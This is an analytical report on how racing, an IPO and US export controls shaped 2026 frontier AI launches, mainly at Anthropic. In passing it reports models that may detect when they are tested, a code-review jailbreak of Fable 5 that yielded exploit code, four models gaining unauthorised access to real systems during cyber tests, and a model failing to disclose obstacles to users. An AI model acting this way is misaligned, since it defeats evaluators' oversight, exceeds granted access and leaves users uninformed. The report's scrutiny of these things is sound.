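Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to have a similar provision. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3, introduced in February 2026, made more of the policy depend on competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin objects that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down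 or stop unilaterally when it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

The new promise closely resembles the result in *Racing to the precipice*, where only a team with a large lead can be careful. The promise binds only the leader, so it may bind nobody in a close race, where no company is clearly ahead. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic's strategy has always been a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for the industry. He argued that this works much better from the frontier, and pointed to costly choices such as strict biological safeguards. Anthropic did make those choices, but a company that makes them voluntarily can stop when a rival catches up.

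### Would more time have changed METR's verdict?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a disaster, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

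The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. More time would probably not have changed their verdict, because the limits on what the models could do already supported it. It probably would not have made them much more confident either, because their doubts were about the evidence itself. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models notice tests more often than it believes. A model that can tell it is being tested could probably still tell after several more weeks of testing. METR (2026) had raised the same problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

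Greater access may matter more. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Reviewers with less access might have been unable to reach that conclusion. The two reviews covered different dangers, though, so the comparison is imperfect.

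An earlier review of the same subject was more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this. The risk may still have been low, but Anthropic was already selling the model without having shown this to an outside reviewer's satisfaction.

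Competition also limited how much METR could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That fear is reasonable for a company with close rivals, but it means competition can weaken public scrutiny without changing a release date.

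The reviews also came too late to affect the launches. METR published its sabotage review five weeks after Opus 4.6 went on sale, and the October review came 19 weeks after Mythos 5 launched. Reviewers could have influenced a launch only if they had received the same evidence beforehand and Anthropic had been willing to wait for their findings.

### Rushed work in biology and medicine

AI developers have launched too few models, and published too little about their testing, for anyone to measure how much racing to release them harms quality, though researchers in other fields have had better data.

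Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public database, which includes objective quality scores for each structure and the dates when the team collected its data and deposited the structure. Hill and Stein used the dates to measure how long each project took. They used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising proteins drew more competing teams, and those teams finished sooner and produced worse structures.

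Work on promising proteins might be worse simply because they are harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose scientists have less to gain from publishing first. The link between a protein's promise and poor-quality work was weaker in these groups. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been about as strong as in other groups.

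*Scooped!*, an earlier study by Hill and Stein, found that losing these races did less harm than the scientists they surveyed believed. Teams beaten to publication were 2.5% less likely to publish their work and received 20% fewer citations. The losing paper got about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. People may therefore rush because they overestimate how much coming second will hurt them. The same could happen at AI companies that have watched customers leave and later return.

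The quality of a protein structure is easier to judge than the safety of an AI model. Other scientists can see a poor score immediately and redo the work, while a developer may not know which dangerous behaviour its tests have missed. Hill and Stein also measured the quality of the finished work rather than its testing, and an AI company could respond to a race by launching a less capable model that it had tested just as carefully.

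Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied something closer to a release decision in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. After a 1992 law led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept deadlines for deciding on new drugs, approvals bunched in the weeks just before those deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning.

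These figures are imprecise because the FDA rarely withdraws a drug. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the estimate would imply about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline, but the interval would allow anything from under 3% to 36%. FDA staff also disputed some of the data. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in an analysis published in 2012.

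Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so they would tend to reach the deadline and cause problems afterwards even if nobody hurried. But some drugs in the comparison group took even longer and missed their deadlines. If difficulty explained everything, those drugs should have caused at least as many problems.

The study supports the worry about GPT-4o more than the worry about GPT-5.2. It suggests that the danger comes from a fixed date arriving while reviewers still have unanswered questions, whether or not anyone has moved that date. The problem could be smaller at AI companies than at the FDA, because a developer can postpone its own launch whenever it likes, as OpenAI did with Astra, and can restrict or withdraw a model within hours. It could also be larger, because an AI company can start selling a model the same day it decides its tests are complete, whereas FDA reviewers do not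 earn money from the drugs they approve.

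## Does the need for capital, or a coming listing, speed releases or slow them?

A company about to sell shares has deadlines that do not depend on whether its model is ready. During an IPO, bankers collect orders from investors over a week or two, and the investors' opinion of the company then largely determines how much money it raises. A successful launch shortly beforehand can raise the share price, while a failed one can lower it or force the company to postpone the sale.

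### Why a listing could push either way

The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's private valuation of $965 billion implied revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. To reach that revenue from its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic would have to grow by 50% to 60% a year for four years. It could hardly grow that fast if customers considered its models second-best, so a well-received launch makes the forecast easier to believe.

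American law also makes a finished model more useful than a promised one to a company going public. In 1995 Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but it excluded IPOs. A company that tells IPO investors about a model it plans to launch therefore takes a legal risk that it could avoid by describing one already on sale.

But securities law also makes a bad launch more expensive. People who buy shares in an IPO can sue over a serious falsehood or omission in the prospectus, and they don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. A company that launches a model in the last weeks before the sale has new facts to disclose and little time to discover them.

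A launch can also hurt a company's gross margin. If a new model attracts more use than the company has chips for, it has to rent compute at short notice and a high price. PitchBook estimated that a gross margin below 35% would reduce Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%. Investors who worry about margins may prefer that a company delay a launch until chips are cheaper.

Which effect is larger depends on how risky the model is. Suppose a successful launch before the sale raises the share price by a proportion g, a serious failure lowers it by l, and the chance of failure is f. Launching before the sale pays only if

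(1 − f) × g > f × l, which means f < g / (g + l)

Anthropic sold about 956 million shares in its IPO at $83 each, so a 5% change in the price was worth about $4 billion to it. That is eight times the $0.5 billion in sales that a four-week delay might have cost. If a successful launch raises the share price by 5% and a failed one lowers it by 20%, or about $16 billion, the company should launch before the sale only if the chance of failure is below 20%. For a small update that would raise the price by just 1%, the limit is a little under 5%.

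These percentages are invented. A well-tested update to an existing model could easily meet such a limit, but a new and less predictable model might not. A coming listing should therefore speed up the release of modest updates and delay riskier models.

### Anthropic's route to the stock market

| Date in 2026 | Steps towards a listing | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic files confidentially | |
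| 8 June | OpenAI files confidentially | |
| 9 June | | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 3 September | | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | OpenAI rules out a listing in 2026 | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 18 September | Reuters reports that Anthropic may launch a model before its IPO | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | |
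| 2 November | Anthropic adds its third-quarter results | |
| 9 November | | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices its shares | |
| 19 November | Trading begins | |

Fable 5 went on sale eight days after Anthropic's confidential filing and one day after OpenAI's. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described the moment as "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact". The dates give little support to the outlet's interpretation, because nobody could buy Anthropic's shares in June. Fortune (2026) thought the filing was meant to signal that Anthropic intended to list before OpenAI, but noted that the listing might come in the summer, the autumn or never.

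Anthropic had also just raised $65 billion from private investors, so it did not need a June launch to pay its bills. An early launch would have increased the sales in the accounts that IPO investors saw in the autumn, though Fable 5's suspension in June reduced that benefit.

The clearest evidence that a listing affected a release decision comes from a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Three sources told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its expected IPO to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from Astra. Six days earlier, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. One source said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. The company declined to comment.

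Investors had reason to worry about two spending figures. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, which manages corporate expenses, and Claude Fable for about 8%. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, weekly spending on OpenAI's models had just exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

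Neither figure meant that Anthropic had lost its market. The Ramp comparison covers one model from each company and leaves out Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Developers on OpenRouter can also switch much more easily than a bank that has built Claude into its systems, and some investors gave Reuters similar reasons for not being very worried. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July, compared with just over $40 billion at OpenAI. But Anthropic was about to ask investors for tens of billions of dollars, so doubts that might otherwise have taken a year to matter could affect its share price within weeks.

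Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 four days after the Reuters report. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company called it the first release since the appeal to slow down and noted that outside evaluators had tested it before release. If METR's ten business days of testing ended before the launch, the testing began by 8 September, ten days before the Reuters report and only five days after Astra went on sale. Anthropic must have had a nearly finished model by then. Astra may have affected when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but it can't have been the reason Anthropic built it.

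Reuters didn't name the model, so its sources may have meant Opus 5.5 or something later. Nobody has reported what release date Anthropic had in mind before Astra appeared, so it's impossible to tell whether the date moved. But according to Reuters, people familiar with Anthropic's plans saw a release as a response to a rival and connected it with the share sale. They also described pressure in the other direction. Some discussions were about how to balance spending on new models against profitability, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive.

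Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that Opus 5.5 outperformed the three-week-old Fable 5.1 and cost 60% less per token. Anthropic seems to have cared more about keeping customers than about showing high sales in its prospectus, since it might otherwise have let them go on paying Fable prices until the listing. The lower price may also reflect a shortage of chips, which a model that is cheaper to run would ease.

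Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, nine days before it set the price of its shares. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Launches Powerful New Models Ahead of Wall Street Debut* (2026), the model was up to 30% faster than the previous version and cost 20% less. This kind of launch makes most sense just before a share sale, because it gives investors some good news and is unlikely to go badly wrong.

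On 18 November Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of them and Anthropic sold the rest, for about $79 billion before fees. The company had been aiming for $70 to $78 a share (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*), and the $5 above the top of that range brought it nearly $5 billion. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Fable 5.2 may have helped raise the price, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the third-quarter results or the general demand for AI shares.

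Anthropic may also have timed its listing around its models. Reuters reported in September that the company had already pushed back its IPO and might wait until after the midterm elections in November. A company that can move both its IPO and its model releases may choose to sell shares when it expects to have a strong model on the market. In that case, a launch shortly before an IPO is not evidence that the company rushed the model.

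Anthropic did not speed up unusually while it prepared to list, though counts this small prove little. It made five of the main launches of 2026 in the five months before its confidential filing and seven in the five and a half months between that filing and its first day of trading, so its monthly rate rose by about a quarter. Over the same periods Google, which had no listing to prepare for, went from two launches to seven, but it was catching up after a delay. Anthropic made one launch in the 24 days between the public S-1 and the start of trading, about its average pace since June.

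### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) connects this with the company's warning that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow development unilaterally, beyond letting in outside evaluators, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over improving AI.

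Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so they include many things that may never happen. A warning that safety work might fall behind doesn't show that it has. The facts in the same pages deserve more weight, because a false one could be costly. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that the company also conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them.

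Anthropic also gave investors some warning that it might have to slow down. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, noted that the filing shows who can pause a release, and asked whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. A week later Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Meeting it would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

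Investors could read all this and still paid more than the top of the planned price range, so few of them seem to have worried about a possible delay. The warning also made it legally safer for Anthropic to slow down later. Eleven days after trading began, the company announced that it was delaying the training of its next model.

### Contracts that need ever more revenue

Anthropic's contracts put it under longer-lasting pressure. According to Rijo, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion by early November, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Mills reports that some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can reduce their use fairly quickly. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could also be in default on other agreements, have to repay debts early and lose access to chips.

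Rijo says the commitments cover the next two decades. Spread evenly, they would cost about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The payments will probably be uneven, but Anthropic will need a steady supply of new models to meet them.

The contracts don't require a launch in any particular month, though. With $131 billion on hand before the IPO and another $79 billion from it, Anthropic could make payments of that size for more than four years without any revenue. A four-week delay that lost $0.5 billion in sales would reduce that cash by about a quarter of one per cent. The need for capital is a much stronger reason for Anthropic to launch regularly than to skip two weeks of testing.

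Investors may notice the cost of growth sooner. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching donations and to $5 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute bought years ahead. If a developer launches a popular model before its cheaper compute arrives, the extra cost of renting appears in its next quarterly accounts.

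Anthropic's revenue growth was also slowing, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz blamed several unpopular Opus models, complaints about how the company stores data from Fable's users, and the strength of Astra. Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter, so it can't explain much of the slowdown. The slowdown gives Anthropic good reason to want a successful launch before it sells shares.

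### Who could overrule a delay

Because Anthropic's founders control the general votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, shareholders who object to a delay can do little about it. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that Anthropic warned investors they might find it hard to replace directors and managers. Anthropic also issued a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, and according to its filing, the holders are mainly business partners. If Google's stake is in these shares, Google can't vote to slow releases of Claude, which competes with its Gemini models.

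According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which takes full control only once enough founders have left. Employees who own shares lose money when the price falls, so they have a personal reason to dislike a long delay. The founders have less reason to, since they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

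Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the real test would come if the public benefit "becomes costly". A low share price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to recruit people who are paid partly in shares, so investors without votes can still influence managers who want to keep spending.

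### OpenAI decides not to list

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing a week after Anthropic, but in September Altman ruled out going public in 2026. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He also said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". In *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) quote him as happy to do the necessary work "as a private company". If he was sincere, he believes a listing would make it harder to put safety first.

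OpenAI also had good financial reasons to delay its listing. Ma recalls that The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. A top consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its IPO and quickly tumbled. In September, war with Iran and high oil prices were still unsettling the markets. OpenAI's operating loss also grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, when revenue passed $10 billion for the first time, according to Wall Street Journal figures in TMTPost's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”*, a Chinese opinion article. PitchBook expected investors to judge OpenAI's offering against Anthropic's margins, a comparison that would have been unfavourable to OpenAI.

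The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's run-rate revenue had stayed at about $50 billion through October and November. Flat revenue would have made an autumn listing harder, but it can't have influenced a decision Altman announced on 12 September. The June report suggests that OpenAI wanted to delay for financial reasons before Altman gave safety as the reason, though both reasons may have been real by September.

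OpenAI did not clearly become more patient about launches after it dropped its IPO plan, as would be expected if the plan had been hurrying them. It pulled GPT-6.1 in late September, but it had already paused Astra in August, before Altman ruled out a listing. It then launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. TMTPost reports the view that the launch was an attack on Anthropic's prices while investors were valuing the company, and argues that OpenAI's losses had left it unable to wait. OpenAI charged $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the same as Anthropic had charged for Fable 5.2 since the previous week.

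The same article contains a more ordinary explanation for the timing. OpenAI had planned the model for October as GPT-6.1 Astra, but stopped it over safety and alignment problems and spent another month retraining it. In this account, OpenAI released the model because the retraining was finished, and Anthropic's IPO fell in the same week by coincidence.

However, OpenAI had not fixed everything. In one of its own tests, the new model failed to tell users about a known obstacle 22% of the time, twice as often as its predecessor. OpenAI published this figure on the day of the launch, so it released the model knowing about the fault. It may have been impatient, or thought the fault tolerable in a model that was better in other ways.

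OpenAI is a poor example of a developer that doesn't depend on investors. It loses more than $10 billion a quarter, so it must keep raising money, and private investors, like public ones, want growth.

### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

SpaceX was due to begin trading on 12 June at a valuation of nearly $1.8 trillion, according to The Next Web. SpaceX is mostly a space company, so a new version of its Grok model could do little for the share price before or after the listing. Grok's launch dates are therefore weak evidence of how investors affect when AI developers release models. SpaceX probably mattered more as a warning to OpenAI.

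Two Chinese developers are better comparisons because they sell little besides AI. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and its competitor MiniMax listed there the next day. Each had launched a model 17 days before its shares began trading, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 on 22 December and MiniMax's M2.1 on 23 December. That looks like strong evidence that companies launch models to support a share sale.

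The releases after the listings weaken the case that Zhipu and MiniMax hurried their December models. Both companies launched another model in mid-February, about five weeks after listing. Zhipu took 83 days to get from GLM-4.6 to its December model, GLM-4.7, and only about 51 more to reach GLM-5. MiniMax took 57 days to get from M2 to its December model, M2.1, and about 51 more to reach M2.5. If the companies had hurried the December models, the first gap should have been unusually short and the second one longer. However, Chinese developers also like to launch before the Lunar New Year, which fell on 17 February, and this may have shortened the second gap.

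Zhipu launched GLM-4.7, the smaller upgrade, before its IPO and GLM-5, a much larger model, afterwards. That order fits the calculation about launch risk, but Zhipu may simply not have finished GLM-5 in time.

### Studies of companies that went public

Economists have studied how going public changes a company's research and investment, but these studies don't measure when it launches products. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, looked at American companies that held patents and filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, then either completed it or withdrew. Companies with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading.

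Bernstein avoided this problem by using changes in the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. When the index fell, more companies gave up on their IPOs, for reasons that had little to do with their own research. Comparing companies whose filings were followed by stronger and weaker markets therefore gives a better estimate of the effect of listing. Going public reduced the quality of a company's own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40%. The number of patents did not clearly change. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed became less productive, and the companies bought more inventions from outside.

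An AI developer that followed this pattern would still release models often after listing, but each model would contain fewer new ideas. Researchers made rich by their shares might leave, as inventors in Bernstein's study did. But most companies in the study were far smaller than Anthropic, and patents measure AI progress poorly because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The private companies invested nearly 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. Private companies also responded more than three times as strongly when investment opportunities changed. The gap was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which suggests that managers of listed companies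 hold back investment to protect short-term profits.

Private companies may also differ from listed ones in ways the researchers couldn't match for, so they followed companies that had listed for reasons other than raising money to invest. Before listing, these companies responded to new opportunities much as other private companies did, and afterwards they responded less.

If the same thing happened at Anthropic, shareholders would make it more reluctant to buy chips and train expensive models. That could delay later models without giving testers any more time, and managers worried about quarterly profits might even launch a finished model sooner to earn money from it. But most of the private companies in the study had only a few owners, often including the managers. Anthropic already had many outside investors who wanted fast growth, so listing changed its position less. The founders' control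 of the votes also gives it more protection from impatient shareholders than most listed companies have.

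## What US export controls and government reviews did to launches and revenue

Unlike Anthropic's shareholders, the US government can make the company withdraw a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving foreigners either model, and Anthropic turned both off for every customer three days after launching them. Two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's chief executive said publicly what kind of launch the company had planned for that day, which makes this case unusually informative.

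### Why a ban on foreign users shut the models off for everyone

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, it received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

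Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as a "deemed export" and be treated much like sending it overseas. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that this could affect an American company that had built Fable into a coding tool its foreign engineers use, or into an automated system that sends requests without anyone logging in. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Opus 4.8 and its other models stayed available.

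Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that such a letter doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). That helps explain how the government could act within three days of a launch.

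The letter may not have been a complete surprise, because Amodei had already resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

### Two accounts of the cause

Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Anthropic and the government disagree about how much this mattered.

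Kessler would not confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, does this kind of work. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) gives a more alarming account, in which the jailbreak unlocked Mythos 5 and the White House worried that China could use it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the problem.

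Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this got past the safeguards, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over jailbreaks this narrow, no frontier developer could launch anything.

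Anthropic's account of the software flaws in Amazon's report is more convincing than the government's, because Anthropic named the models it tested and the government has not published its assessment. But a weak model's ability to find an easy flaw doesn't show what Fable would have found in better-protected software with the same prompts. Anthropic also says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but outsiders can't verify this.

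The ban on foreigners is an odd response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak would be just as useful to an American criminal. The ban makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about China. Semafor reported suspicions that Chinese developers were distilling the model (training their own models on its answers). But the department may have banned only foreigners because the law it had, export controls, applies only to them.

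Some people suspected that the ban came from a grudge, because in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Others thought Anthropic had brought the ban on itself. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus says that Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand", because it had described Mythos as too dangerous to release. If those warnings were partly marketing, as sceptics said in April, it was risky marketing. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that a grudge was the only reason for the ban, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

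A later launch probably would not have prevented the shutdown. Anthropic says that it, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Another month of testing might have turned up Amazon's technique, but Anthropic said at launch that it expected people to keep finding narrow ways around the safeguards.

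### How the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the previous safeguards did. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the government's own tester, evaluated the new safeguards and the ones in place when the Commerce Department acted, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

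On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The new classifier was only part of the settlement. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic made several security commitments. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also lend staff to government evaluators and set aside compute for their tests. These promises also apply to future launches, so the shutdown could affect Anthropic's release dates long after Fable's return.

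### What the shutdown cost in sales

Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that the government could impose similar restrictions again and that they could badly damage its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report, also includes a warning about "material revenue losses", but that warning concerns the dispute with the Pentagon. The report gives no figure for sales lost in June.

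A rough estimate is possible. In May Anthropic stated a run-rate revenue of $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which is about $129 million a day. Suppose Fable would have brought in 10% of that. Suppose also that 80% of its users switched to Opus, which cost half as much per token, and the rest spent nothing. For each dollar of Fable sales, Anthropic would then have kept 40 cents and lost 60. Over 18 days the loss is

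$129 million × 0.10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) × 18 ≈ $140 million

The 10% and 80% are assumptions, not reported figures. The table varies them and rounds the results to the nearest $5 million.

| Change from the starting case | Lost sales |
|---|---|
| None | $140 million |
| Fable would have brought in 5% of revenue | $70 million |
| Fable would have brought in 25% of revenue | $350 million |
| All of its users switch to Opus | $115 million |
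| Only half of its users switch to Opus | $175 million |
| Users who switch need twice as many tokens for the same work | $45 million |
| Run-rate revenue was already $65 billion | $190 million |
| $65 billion, a 25% share, and only half switch | $600 million |

Fable's share of revenue matters most but is hard to estimate. In September, Fable accounted for about 8% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracks across all developers. If half of the total went to Anthropic, Fable's share of Anthropic's sales to those businesses would have been 16%. But a model rarely reaches its full share in its first three weeks. Anthropic had also included Fable in subscriptions until about 22 June, so for more than half of the shutdown it would have earned little extra from subscribers anyway.

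The lost profit was probably smaller than the lost sales. Fable needed a lot of compute, which Anthropic was short of, so the company could use the freed chips to serve other models.

A loss of $140 million would be too small to notice in Anthropic's published results. All 18 days of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, when revenue was between $11 billion and $12 billion, judging from the third-quarter figure and growth rate. The loss would be about 1% of that, and even $600 million would be only about 5%. Revenue grew much faster that quarter than in the next one, when Fable was on sale throughout. The shutdown may have driven some customers away permanently, but the third quarter had other problems too.

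Anthropic's run-rate revenue doesn't show the effect of the suspension either. It rose from $47 billion in May to more than $65 billion by the end of July, but Fable had been back for a month by then, so the later figure leaves out the days when it was unavailable. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* similarly points out that two readings about two and a half months apart can't isolate the effect. The figures do rule out a collapse in sales. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to about $67 billion a year, so growth seems to have slowed after July, when customers could use Fable again.

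### What the shutdown did to forecasts of the listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO eleven days before the letter arrived. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares the forecasting company's estimates from before the shutdown with new ones from 18 June, when nobody knew how long the shutdown would last. The low and high figures are the limits of an 80% range.

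| Forecast | Before the shutdown | During the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for pricing the IPO | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Late end of the range | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | About 88% | About 78% |
| Median market value 90 days after the IPO | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Low end of that value | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Run-rate revenue in May 2027 (median) | $93 billion | $93 billion |

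FutureSearch thought the shutdown would barely affect sales but could complicate the listing. Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice. If the SEC's staff asked for another round of changes to that part of the prospectus, the IPO could slip from December into 2027. FutureSearch also expected investors to pay less for the shares if the dispute was still unresolved. It attributed the small rise in the median value to SpaceX's successful listing.

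The late end of the date range probably moved less than the table suggests. FutureSearch's earlier forecast stopped at 21 May 2027 and gave an 88% chance of an IPO by then. The late end of an 80% range is the date by which an IPO has a 90% chance of having happened, so it must have been somewhat later than 21 May.

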